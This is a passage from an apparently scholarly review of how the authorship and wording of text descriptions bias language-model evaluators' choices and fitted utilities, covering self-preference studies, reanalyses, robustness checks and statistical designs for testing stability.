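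*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human ratings as the standard of comparison. Nine models scored one another's answers, and a regression estimated how much each model favoured its own answers beyond what the human ratings would predict, with separate terms for how strictly each model scored and for any favouritism towards related models. Human ratings are a reasonable standard for the quality of answers, but for outcome descriptions, a comparison with human choices could falsely suggest self-preference. In the experiments that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyses, all five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions over those written by people, while human judges usually didn't. Compared with those judges, GPT-4 would seem to favour its own descriptions because it wrote them, even though the other models favoured them too.

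A study of outcomes also needs a separate term for favouritism towards related models. To estimate it, the researcher needs at least two models from each of several developers. With only one such pair, the researcher can't distinguish an effect of shared training from a peculiarity of those two models.

### Adding rewritten text

The researcher can also use a crossed design to test neutral rewriting. If an outside model restates each of the 160 descriptions in a plain style, there are 320 texts and three factors (outcome, author and version). These texts form 51,040 possible pairs, but 640 are enough to answer the main questions: the 240 same-outcome pairs in their original wording, the same 240 pairs after rewriting, and 160 pairs that match each description with its own rewrite. At 20 answers per pair, the test requires 12,800 answers.

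If P's wording is worth 0.3 more than Q's in the originals and 0.1 more in the rewrites, rewriting has removed two thirds of the author effect. Calculating the change for each outcome and then averaging over the 40 keeps outcomes as the unit of replication.

Because all the authors worked from the same sheet, the rewriter may turn several versions into exactly the same sentence. The evaluator doesn't need to compare two identical versions, but the pair should still count as a difference of zero. Dropping such pairs would leave only those that still show traces of their authors, making the rewriting look less effective than it was.

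Comparing originals with their rewrites can show whether the plain style reduces the appeal of some outcomes more than others. If evaluators choose the original 70% of the time for outcomes about friendship and 50% for those about money, the plain style puts the friendship outcomes at a disadvantage. But the rewriter may have changed facts as well as style, which could also explain the difference.

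*RATE* (2024) addresses a similar problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. It uses a second rewrite to reverse the change the first made. If the first rewrite changed only the intended feature, the second should restore the original scores. In an outcome study, the rewriter could turn each plain version back into its author's style, and the researcher could compare the plain version with this restored text instead of with the original. Both texts would then have passed through the rewriter, so many of its accidental changes should cancel. This requires another 160 texts, and the second rewrite may introduce its own errors.

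### When a cheaper design is enough

A crossed design adds little if the descriptions come from a fixed template. It is also unnecessary for comparing the averages of broad categories, where a balanced pool is enough, or for ranking outcomes whose content utilities are far apart.

In other cases, the researcher can begin with the 240 same-outcome pairs, which take 4,800 of the 43,200 answers. If each author's versions win close to half of their comparisons, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, wording probably doesn't shift choices by more than about 7 points on average. That may be precise enough for the researcher to stop there, although an average effect near zero can hide effects that favour an author on some outcomes and hurt the same author on others.

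Fully crossing 500 outcomes would require 2,000 texts, including 500 sentences from each person. A better plan is to cross 40 outcomes chosen at random and have one author describe each of the others. The researcher can then correct the remaining 460 utilities for the measured author effects, if the authors worked from fact sheets throughout and the interaction is small. If the interaction is large, an average correction could make some utilities less accurate, and any close comparison between two outcomes needs several versions of both descriptions.

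## What experiments with several writers and several evaluators have found

In the published experiments closest to a crossed design on outcomes, models choose between products, papers or films, or judge job candidates and medical answers. Several models write the texts and several evaluate them, so researchers can distinguish tastes the evaluators share from each evaluator's preference for its own writing.

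### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer an item when a model, rather than a person, has described it. They collected 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a text written by a person (the seller's description, the paper's abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary). GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote their own versions. The same five models then chose between a model's version and the person's, seeing each pair in both orders. All five date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind current models.

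The prompts asked about the item rather than the writing. In an earlier version of the paper, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, give the wording. The evaluator had to recommend one product to a client, "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical". For papers, it had to pick the one more suitable for a literature review. Thirteen research assistants also made these choices, six for each kind of item, but only for texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5:

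| Model-written text | People who chose it | Models that chose it | Models' utility lead for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | 1.23 |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | 0.15 |

The last column gives the difference in utility implied by the models' choices, with the noise of a difference set to 1. GPT-4's lead over the sellers is more than twice the author effect of 0.5 that reversed the ranking in the invented example with categories A and B.

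Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models favour model-written text more than people do, because a text that people also prefer may be better. They describe their human test as preliminary. The human figures matter less for preference elicitation. If everyone prefers GPT-4's abstracts because they are clearer, the clarity still raises a fitted utility without changing what the text describes, so the whole lead of 0.77 for papers would be an author effect.

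The share of each lead that comes from wording depends on what the writers knew. For products, GPT-4 extracted a list of features from the seller's text, and each writer worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writers read the full text and decided what to mention. For films, they received only the title and year, so they had to write the plot from memory. The product comparison is therefore closest to a crossed design, in which writers share a fact sheet, and it also has the largest lead.

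The prompt also told the writers to make each product attractive to buyers, an instruction nobody would give for a description of an outcome. This instruction explains little of GPT-4's success. In the earlier version of the paper, a second prompt asked for a plain product listing and left out the title. GPT-4 still chose its own descriptions over the sellers' 87% of the time, compared with 88% under the advertising prompt.

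In *Reply to Yu et al*, part of a later exchange about the experiment, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) suggest that models may react to stylistic regularities typical of other models' text. A "halo effect" would then lead them to favor the product because they liked the prose. This kind of author effect would matter for outcomes, though the experiment didn't isolate its cause.

### Testing for an own-model premium

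The table can't show whether GPT-4 likes GPT-4's text more than other models do. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a 2026 reanalysis by Dmitrij Żatuchin, addresses this question using 21,828 valid choices from the experiment's public records. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that it matters to his business whether models share one taste or each prefer their own text. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the original public counts.

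For each kind of item, the results form a grid with five writers and five evaluators. The entry $y_{ij}$ is the share of choices in which evaluator $j$ picked writer $i$'s text over the person's. Żatuchin models it as

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the general appeal of writer $i$'s text to evaluators, and $b_j$ is evaluator $j$'s general tendency to pick model-written text. The own-model premium is $\gamma$, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. The effects are measured as shares of choices rather than utilities.

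Each writer and each evaluator has exactly one cell in which a model judges its own text, so the estimate of $\gamma$ equals the average of those five cells minus the average of the other 20. This difference is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013 for products, −0.010 for papers and 0.054 for films. The pooled premium is 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046.

Żatuchin checked these figures with a permutation test, which estimates how often a premium this large would appear if it made no difference who wrote the text. Five evaluators can be paired with five writers in 120 ways, and only one pairing matches each model with itself. He recalculated the premium for each pairing as if it were the true one. For the pooled data, 17 pairings gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 17/120, or 0.14. Films came closest to a clear result, with 8 such pairings out of 120.

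The models wrote the film summaries from memory, so an evaluator's own summary also matched the plot as it remembered it. The film result may therefore reflect a preference for that version of the plot rather than for the wording.

Differences between writers were far larger than the premium. Within each grid, the writer effects spanned 0.18 to 0.26. All five evaluators preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the sellers', choosing them 77% to 95% of the time. In just 4 of 15 cases, a writer's own model favoured its text more than every other evaluator did.

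A writer whose text wins 80% of the time is about 0.6 higher on the utility scale than one whose text wins 60%. Adding a premium of 0.019 to a 70% share raises utility by about 0.06, and adding the upper end of the premium's interval raises it by about 0.14.

To check whether the test could have found a premium, Żatuchin simulated data with premiums of known size and counted how often the test detected them. It detected a pooled premium of 3.4 percentage points in 80% of simulations and one of 5 points in 97%. The failure to find a premium therefore makes one of 5 points unlikely for these five models, but it is almost no evidence against one of 2 points.

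#### Why more answers would not have helped

A regression on the individual choices makes the premium look highly significant because it ignores the variation specific to each pairing of writer and evaluator. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs, it picked them 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142 over the same runs. With about 400 valid answers per run, chance alone would typically move the share by only two or three points.

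The standard error of the premium shows what extra data can achieve:

$$\text{SE}(\gamma) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}{k-1}}$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of models, $n$ the number of valid choices per cell, $p$ a typical share and $\sigma$ the variation specific to each cell. Żatuchin estimates $\sigma$ at 0.037. With five models, 200 choices per cell and a share of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.025. Raising $n$ to 3,000 lowers it only to 0.019, because more choices don't reduce $\sigma$. Using ten models with 200 choices per cell lowers the standard error to 0.016 and takes 20,000 choices in total, compared with 75,000 for five models with 3,000 choices per cell.

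The chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 in one kind of item is 66% with five models and 200 choices per cell. It rises to 85% with five models and 3,000 choices per cell, and to 92% with ten models and 200 choices per cell.

#### What position bias did

Position bias was strong enough to hide a preference in individual cells. In the median run, the evaluator picked the same position in both orders for 40% of the items. These items pull a cell's share towards one half, and removing them changed the share by 0.145 on average.

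This would bias the premium if evaluators relied on position more when judging their own text, as Llama 3.1 70B did with products. It chose by position for 72% of the items it had described, and including those items lowered its share for its own text from 0.83 to 0.63. Mixtral's results moved in the opposite direction. Żatuchin could make this comparison for only four sets of texts, by three writers. On average, evaluators favoured their own text slightly less than other evaluators favoured it, by 0.026 with the position-driven items and 0.025 without them. Position bias therefore seems to have distorted individual cells much more than the average premium.

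### Passages that models wrote from memory

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger premium in a grid of writers and readers. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 served as both. The researchers gave each reader factual questions along with two passages of about 100 words, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one passage led to the correct answer. They traced each answer to one of the passages and scored the reader's reliance on a scale from −1 (always Wikipedia) to 1 (always the model's passage).

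Żatuchin applied the same analysis to the questions that Wikipedia answered correctly and found a premium of 0.148, with a p-value of 1 in 24, the lowest possible with four models. This premium is on a scale from −1 to 1, while the 0.019 from the other experiment is a change in the share of answers taken from the model's passage. In those units, 0.148 is 0.074, or about four times the premium in the other experiment.

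Part of the own-model premium may be a preference for related models. When Żatuchin added a term for models from the same family, the own-model premium was 0.203 and the family effect was 0.163, both on the longer scale. With only two families, the family effect was not clearly different from zero.

The main difficulty is that a model's own passage also repeats what the model already believes. To test one aspect of this agreement, Tan and colleagues asked the models the same questions without any passages and kept only the cases in which the unaided answer, the Wikipedia passage's answer and the model passage's answer all differed.

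In their figures, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B relied on their own passages about 0.13 more than on each other's before this filter, and about 0.12 more after it. On a second set of questions, the gap was 0.11 both times. Agreement with the final answer therefore can't explain most of the gap. But a passage contains many claims besides the answer, and the model reading it may still agree with those. Each pairing also had its own set of questions, so the comparison did not hold content constant.

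The experiment also overstates models' preference for one another's prose. The Wikipedia passages were fixed-length extracts that often broke off mid-topic, while the models wrote complete passages. After Tan and colleagues cut the models' passages in the same way, GPT-3.5's reliance on them fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22.

### Cover letters from eleven models

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, used newer models and a much larger grid. They matched each of ten real job advertisements with 50 real CVs, 25 that fit the job closely and 25 that fit it less well. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters. Nine of the writers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also served as evaluators. The other two writers were small models that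 run on a laptop.

The evaluators scored candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. With four repetitions, this came to 414,000 evaluations. To compare writers, Pagan and colleagues averaged each evaluator's scores for a candidate across all eleven letters and calculated how far each letter's score was above or below that average.

When evaluators saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 above average and Llama 3.1 8B's scored 0.53 below. The 0.98 difference is about half the 1.89 gap between closely and less closely matched candidates. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage of any writer fell from 0.45 to 0.12, while the gap between the two groups of candidates was 2.12. Evaluators also agreed less about the writers, as the average correlation between their rankings of letters for the same candidate fell from 0.63 to 0.27.

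GPT-4o-mini's letters had the largest drop in score when evaluators also saw the CV, from 0.44 above average to 0.05 below. They followed the language of the job advertisement more closely than any other model's, and such a letter may look convincing to an evaluator who can't see the candidate's actual experience.

That possibility matters because the facts were not held constant across letters. Every writer received the same CV and advertisement and was told to check the letter's claims against the CV and omit anything uncertain. But each writer chose which experience to mention, and Pagan and colleagues do not report checking the letters for accuracy. Their writer effects therefore reflect both wording and the choice of facts.

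#### What the text features explain

To find the features behind these preferences, Pagan and colleagues fitted a regression for each evaluator that predicted its scores for letters shown individually from 19 measurements, such as word count, readability and emotional tone. Similarity to the job advertisement had the largest average coefficient, at 0.83, followed by readability at 0.30. All nine evaluators tended to give higher scores to letters that were more similar to the advertisement. A letter can match the advertisement more closely by borrowing its phrases or by mentioning more of the required skills, and only the borrowed phrases would be purely an effect of wording.

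Pagan and colleagues also tested whether the writer's identity matters beyond these text features. The job, the candidate's quality and the evaluator's strictness explained 66.9% of the variation in scores for letters alone. Adding the writer's identity raised this to 69.5%, and adding the text features instead raised it to 70.6%. They conclude that evaluators respond to little beyond the measured features.

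This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The features also differ among letters by the same writer, so they could explain more variation overall without accounting for all of the difference between writers. A stronger test would add the writer's identity to a model that already contains the features.

#### Own-model results

With the CV present, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters, at −0.001. Pagan and colleagues call these figures self-preference, but they include the shared author effect. On average, the nine evaluators scored DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters 0.10 above average and those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.12 above. Subtracting these amounts leaves about 0.12 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

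#### Writing against qualifications

Pagan and colleagues also tested whether a letter's author could affect rankings when the candidates themselves differed. They ranked the 50 candidates for each job by an evaluator's scores for their CVs alone, then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by Llama 3.1 8B and the bottom 25 candidates letters written by DeepSeek V3.2. Compared with using Llama's letters for everyone, this pushed an additional 7.3% (about two in 25) of the stronger candidates out of the top half. This was the most damaging combination of writers they found, but it shows that an author effect can persist when the options differ in content and the evaluator has other information about them.

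### Medical answers and the size of the premium

The largest own-model premium comes from the newest models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). The average was almost the same, 1.26 places, when the scoring criteria were removed from the prompt.

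Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but its premium was only 0.97 places because the other models also ranked them highly. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above just 30.2% of the others, but it still had a premium of 0.73 places because the other models ranked them even lower.

The experiments differ mainly in how much the writers decided for themselves:

| Experiment | Writers × evaluators | What the writers shared | Taste shared by evaluators | Own-model premium |
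|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurito and colleagues, reanalysed | 5 × 5 | A feature list, a paper, or a film's title and year | Writers differ by 18 to 26 percentage points | 1.9 points, perhaps none |
| Tan and colleagues, reanalysed | 4 × 4 | Only the question | Readers rely on model passages more than on Wikipedia | 7.4 points |
| Pagan and colleagues | 11 × 9 | The CV and job advertisement | Writers differ by 0.98 points out of 10, letters alone | About 0.02 to 0.12 points for three models, with the CV |
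| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | 8 × 8 | Only the question | Average ranks run from 1.89 to 6.99 | 1.22 places out of 8 |

The premiums are measured in different units, but the clearest ones come from experiments in which writers received only a question and supplied the content. A medical answer includes decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and a model that would make the same decisions again may rank the answer highly because it agrees with them. The wide range of average ranks reflects the quality of the medical decisions as well as the writing.

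Newer models might also favour their own text more than models from 2024 did. Chae and colleagues' experiment with ready-made story sentences is some evidence against this. Its evaluators included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the average premium was close to zero when models chose content without writing it.

The premium varied considerably around that average. When Chae and colleagues let it differ among the ten evaluators, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, depending on what the evaluators were scoring. The particular model whose utilities a researcher wants to measure may therefore favour or penalise its own wording, even though the average premium is near zero. To find out whether newer models favour their own wording, researchers would need to have them write from a common fact sheet, which none of these experiments did.

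### From products and candidates to states of the world

These evaluators decided which product to recommend, which candidate to hire or which answer was best. In preference elicitation, an evaluator decides which state of the world it would prefer. In both kinds of task, the evaluator chooses between things described to it in text, but the tasks differ in whether the text is evidence about the thing it describes.

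An evaluator can reasonably let good writing count in favour of a cover letter or an abstract. An abstract is a sample of the paper's prose, and a cover letter is a sample of the candidate's writing if the evaluator assumes that the candidate wrote it. A description of an outcome, such as a fall in poverty, only stipulates what happens, so better wording doesn't make the fall any larger. One source of author effects is therefore mostly absent from choices between outcomes.

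Products are more like outcomes in this respect, because a well-written advertisement is weak evidence that a kayak is good. Yet GPT-4's lead was larger for products than for papers or films. The whole effect is therefore unlikely to come from evaluators treating good writing as evidence that the thing described is good, and a halo effect could apply to outcomes too.

#### The question can change the effect

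In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B to judge the same passages on quality and on suitability for answering a particular question. Some passages were written by people, and others were the two models' rewrites of those passages, which kept the facts. GPT-3.5 rated the quality of the models' passages 0.13 to 0.20 points higher than that of the people's on a scale from 1 to 5. It showed no clear preference when judging suitability, with differences between 0.00 and 0.09.

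Llama 2 did not follow this pattern consistently. When the question changed, its preference for its own text over human-written text fell from 0.37 to 0.23 on one set of passages but grew from 0.24 to 0.56 on the other. These are old models, but the experiment shows that an author effect measured with one question may shrink, disappear or grow with another. Like the question about suitability, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" draws attention to the content. That might reduce the effect of wording, though Llama 2's results show that it need not.

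#### One sentence instead of a page

The cover letters averaged 288 to 370 words, depending on the writer, and the passages in the question-answering experiment ran to about 100 words, while an outcome description may have only ten. Many features that distinguished the letters, such as the number of paragraphs, can't vary in a one-sentence description. In the medical experiment, doubling the length of an answer was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in its rank, but length matters less when every description is short.

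All of this suggests that author effects are smaller for outcomes. But the evaluator usually has only a short description, like a letter without a CV, and writers differed most when there was no CV. Background knowledge may partly replace the CV. A model trained on a great deal of text about poverty can judge a 10% fall however the sentence is phrased. It has less background on an unfamiliar policy proposal, so the wording may determine how it interprets the policy.

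The answer formats also differ. Laurito and colleagues let the evaluator reply freely and used a second prompt to extract its choice, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single letter. A free reply lets the model discuss features that only one description mentions. The experiments provide no evidence on whether this makes wording matter more or less.

#### Which numbers to carry over

Comparisons between a model's text and a person's are most relevant to sets that mix outcomes written by people and by models, like the questions of Wang and colleagues. If generator models wrote every outcome, the difference between models is more relevant. That difference was about 0.6 in utility between a writer chosen 60% of the time and one chosen 80%.

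The best estimate of the own-model premium depends on how the researcher obtained the descriptions. Generators that work from a fact sheet have few opportunities to add claims they agree with, so the most relevant estimate is the 0.019 found for products, papers and films, although it comes from old models. Generators that invent outcomes or give reasons for policies add their own content, as the writers of the medical answers did, so a researcher using them should allow for a larger premium, even if part of it reflects agreement rather than a preference for familiar prose.

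The shared author effect is harder to estimate for a one-sentence description. If GPT-4 kept a quarter of its lead of 1.23 over the sellers in such descriptions, its advantage would be about 0.3, and an evaluator would choose an outcome described by GPT-4 over an equally valuable one described by a person 62% of the time. If GPT-4 kept a tenth of its lead, the evaluator would do so 55% of the time.

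## Testing whether utilities stay stable when authorship changes

The direct way to measure how much authorship affects utilities is to fit them twice, using different authors' descriptions of the same outcomes. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed something else, such as the language, the question or the answer format, and checked whether preferences stayed the same.

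### What the robustness checks changed

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under five kinds of change:

| Check | What changed | Did the descriptions change? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian or Spanish | Yes, every word |
| Syntax | Capital letters, punctuation, spacing and typing errors | Perhaps, in spelling and layout |
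| Framing | The question, such as "Which of these choices would you select?" | No |
| Option labels | A and B, Red and Blue, 1 and 2, and others | No |
| Software context | Long records of programming work before the question | No |

Mazeika and colleagues aligned the means of the resulting utilities and calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of versions. This correlation is 1 when the two sets of utilities, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 when they are unrelated. They show the correlations as heatmaps and describe them as high for all five checks.

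As the software record before the question grew longer, they measured the utilities of seven randomly chosen options at ten points and fitted a line to each option's utilities. For GPT-4o-mini, the slopes ranged from −0.06 to 0.07, which they call minimal drift. But if those slopes are per measuring point, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 over the whole record, twice the author effect of 0.3 in the earlier examples. In a separate test, they varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the fitted means correlated above 0.99.

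Mazeika and colleagues included a set of random utilities between −3 and 3 as a baseline, but this is easy to beat. Two unrelated sets of 500 numbers usually have a correlation within about 0.1 of zero, so a correlation of 0.5 between two fits would be far above the baseline even though the fits would still differ a great deal.

None of the five checks changes the author. The checks on framing, labels and software records leave the descriptions unchanged, and the check on typing errors keeps the author's phrasing. Translation comes closest because it replaces every word, but the original author still decided which facts to include and in what order. For example, a carbon tax described as a way "to reduce greenhouse gas emissions" keeps that stated benefit in Korean. In the experiment on passages about financial risk, translating into another language and back also left most signs of authorship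 intact.

Utilities can correlate highly between languages even when authorship has a large effect on them. Suppose a generator model wrote the health outcomes and a person wrote the money outcomes. If the model's authorship raises the health utilities and this advantage survives translation, the English and Korean fits contain the same error, which makes them agree more closely.

### Changing the question format

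Larger changes to the procedure can produce very different rankings. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes that concern the models themselves, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Each model answered in five formats. The first was the forced choice of Mazeika and colleagues, and in the second the model predicted its own forced choice. In two others, the model was offered points for accepting a drawback, and Hung recorded how large the drawback grew before the model stopped. In the last, the model was asked directly how much of one outcome was worth how much of another.

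Averaged over the models, forced choices correlated at 0.99 with predictions of those choices, and the two cost formats correlated at 0.86 with each other. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with one cost format and at −0.29 with the other. Using the five models with complete data, Hung estimated that 87.6% of what distinguished one model's ranking from another's depended on the format. In 200 simulated studies with no format effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average and at most 44.2%.

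The formats may measure different things, since accepting something undesirable in exchange for points isn't the same task as choosing between two states of the world. Hung also notes that an error in the direction of one scale could explain the negative correlation. The experiment shows that utilities can agree almost perfectly between two similar formats and not at all with a third, so the agreement in the robustness checks may not extend to changes they didn't test. The experiment isn't evidence about authorship, because the outcomes stayed the same.

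*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that changed the wording of the choices themselves. It compares how often models choose a safe option when a scenario describes gains and when it describes losses. For each model, the difference between these two rates was measured on the original scenarios and two paraphrases. When models had no additional information, that difference varied across the three wordings by 7 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models were very sensitive to paraphrase, even though the experiment did not deliberately change the author.

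### Designing the swap

The simplest direct test fits utilities once with P describing all 40 outcomes and again with Q describing all 40. This test would miss the shared author effect, which cancels within each fit, so the two sets of utilities could agree perfectly even if the evaluator strongly preferred P's wording. The test detects only the content-by-author interaction.

To detect the shared effect, the researcher has to mix the authors within each set and then swap them. In the earlier example with categories A and B, the utility gap was 0.2 when the generator model described A and the person described B, and −0.8 after they changed places. The average of the two gaps recovers the difference in content, and half the distance between them recovers the author effect:

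$$\frac{0.2+(-0.8)}{2}=-0.3 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.2-(-0.8)}{2}=0.5$$

The average still includes any tendency of both authors to write better about one category.

### Aligning the zero and the scale

Each fit has its own zero and unit, so researchers have to align both before comparing individual utilities across fits. They usually align the zeros by subtracting each fit's mean, but then a change in some items shifts the values of all the others. If a new author's wording raises the utilities of a tenth of the items by 0.3, the mean rises by 0.03. After subtraction, those items appear to have risen by 0.27 and all the others to have fallen by 0.03.

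A better method is to include some descriptions that are identical in both sets, such as template sentences about sums of money, and set the zero at their average utility. These shared items can also set the unit. Dividing each set of fitted utilities by its own standard deviation is riskier because it can hide a real effect. If Q's vivid writing makes good outcomes sound better and bad ones sound worse, the utilities spread out, and the division removes that difference in spread.

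The researcher can avoid aligning separate utility scales by fitting a single utility model to both authors' descriptions, as in a crossed design, and including some comparisons between the two sets.

### How closely two fits could agree

Two fits of the same descriptions also differ, because each uses a limited number of answers. To find out how much, the researcher fits P's descriptions twice with fresh answers, and does the same for Q's. The correlation between repeat fits is the ceiling for any comparison between authors. A standard formula from psychology then corrects the correlation between authors for this noise:

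$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{PQ}}{\sqrt{r_{PP}\,r_{QQ}}}$$

Suppose the two fits of P's descriptions correlate at 0.95, the two fits of Q's at 0.93, and P's with Q's at 0.90. The corrected correlation is 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96, so noise accounts for most, but not all, of the apparent disagreement. If P's and Q's fits had correlated at 0.94, the corrected value would be 1.00, and the correlation would show no sign of an authorship effect.

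The repeat fits have to include every source of noise that affects the comparison between authors. Zhou and Ackerman elicited preferences at temperature zero, which makes a model's answers almost deterministic. Repeating the same questions would then give nearly the same utilities and a ceiling close to 1, even if a different selection of pairs would change the fit. The researcher should use one list of pairs for every fit, or calculate the ceiling from fits to different random halves of the pairs.

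Repeat runs also can't show how an ordinary change of wording would affect the results. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, explains that effects specific to one prompt and one model recur in every run. Agreement between runs therefore supports conclusions about that prompt and model only. Likewise, agreement between repeat fits supports conclusions only about the descriptions used, since every fit contains the same phrases.

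The researcher should also ask P to write a second version of each description. If the utilities shift as much between P's two versions as they do between P's and Q's descriptions, the evaluator is sensitive to wording but not to who wrote the descriptions.

### Predicting choices across authors

Another test uses utilities fitted to one author's descriptions to predict choices between another author's descriptions. The researcher fits utilities to P's texts, predicts which of two outcomes the evaluator will choose when Q describes both, and counts the correct predictions. The researcher then compares the result with that of a fit to Q's own texts, tested on pairs left out of that fit.

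That standard is below 100% even without a change of author. Zhou and Ackerman's fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 92.1% for policies. If utilities from P's policy descriptions predicted 91% of the choices between Q's descriptions, the change of author would have lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Predictions can be noticeably less accurate when the wording of a prompt changes. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), a study of how assigned characteristics change a model's answers, used coefficients fitted to one set of prompts to predict answers to another. When the wording changed, newly fitted coefficients predicted better than adapted old ones in all six comparisons. When only the examples in the prompt changed, the old coefficients remained useful for two of the models.

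When each set has one author, this test, like the correlation, cannot detect an author effect shared by all the texts in a set, because the effect cancels. The researcher should also predict choices in which P describes one outcome and Q the other. If P's texts win 58% of the comparisons that the utilities predict to be even, P's wording has an advantage of about 0.2.

### Deciding in advance what counts as stable

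Almost any change of wording will have some effect, so testing whether the effect is exactly zero is uninformative. The measure in *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how models judge texts under differently worded instructions, registers a loss of agreement whenever two prompts lead to different answer probabilities. A loss of exactly zero can therefore be ruled out before collecting data. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the benchmark's tasks, by 0.034 for judgments of relevance and 0.181 for judgments of coherence. All four reductions were statistically significant, so researchers have to compare their sizes to judge which ones matter.

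A researcher should therefore choose the largest acceptable shift before seeing the results. For the gap between two categories, it might be 0.1, which would move a choice probability from 50% to 54%. The limit should depend on the claim, because a shift of 0.1 could reverse a lead of 0.05 but would barely affect a lead of 0.8.

The utilities count as stable if the whole confidence interval for the shift lies within the margin. Suppose the gap moves by 0.02 when the author changes. With a standard error of 0.04, the 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, which is inside the margin. With a standard error of 0.10, it runs from −0.14 to 0.18, which includes zero but extends beyond the margin, so the result shows neither a statistically significant shift nor stability.

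This standard is harder to meet than it may seem. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.2 for each author, P's and Q's versions of an outcome differ by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.28. With 20 health and 20 money outcomes, replacing P with Q changes the gap between the categories by an amount with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28^2}{20}+\frac{0.28^2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

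The 90% interval then extends about 0.15 in each direction. Even if the observed shift were zero, the experiment couldn't show that the gap is stable to within 0.1. Showing this would require more than 40 outcomes in each category, however many answers the researcher collected about each outcome.

### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation is the measure that Mazeika and colleagues use for their robustness checks, but it can stay close to 1 while an important comparison reverses. Suppose that 500 utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and that a new author's wording raises 50 of them, all in one category, by 0.3. If that category contains the usual mixture of high and low utilities, the shifts have a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0081$, and the correlation between the old and new utilities is

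$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.0081}} \approx 0.996$$

Suppose the category was originally 0.1 below another category whose author stayed the same. With the noise in the utility difference set to 1, the evaluator chose it over the other category 46% of the time. After the shift it is 0.2 above, and the evaluator chooses it 58% of the time. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the utilities had hardly changed, although the two categories had switched order.

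Prediction accuracy is no more sensitive to the shift than the correlation is. If the utilities are normally distributed, the shift reverses the order of only about 1.5% of pairs, since most pairs either contain no shifted item or have utilities too far apart to switch order. Even if the new wording raised the 50 utilities by a full unit, enough to move an item's chance of being chosen from 50% to 84%, the correlation would still be about 0.96.

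Conversely, if the shifts are unrelated to the original utilities, a correlation of 0.99 is compatible with a typical shift of 0.14 per outcome, and a correlation of 0.98 with a typical shift of 0.20. For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, and its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are political allies, also correlated at 0.98. Its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

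The average shift in each category is more informative than the overall correlation. A plot of each item's shift against its original utility would also show whether changing the author stretched the scale or moved one group of outcomes.

### Why exchange rates are more fragile

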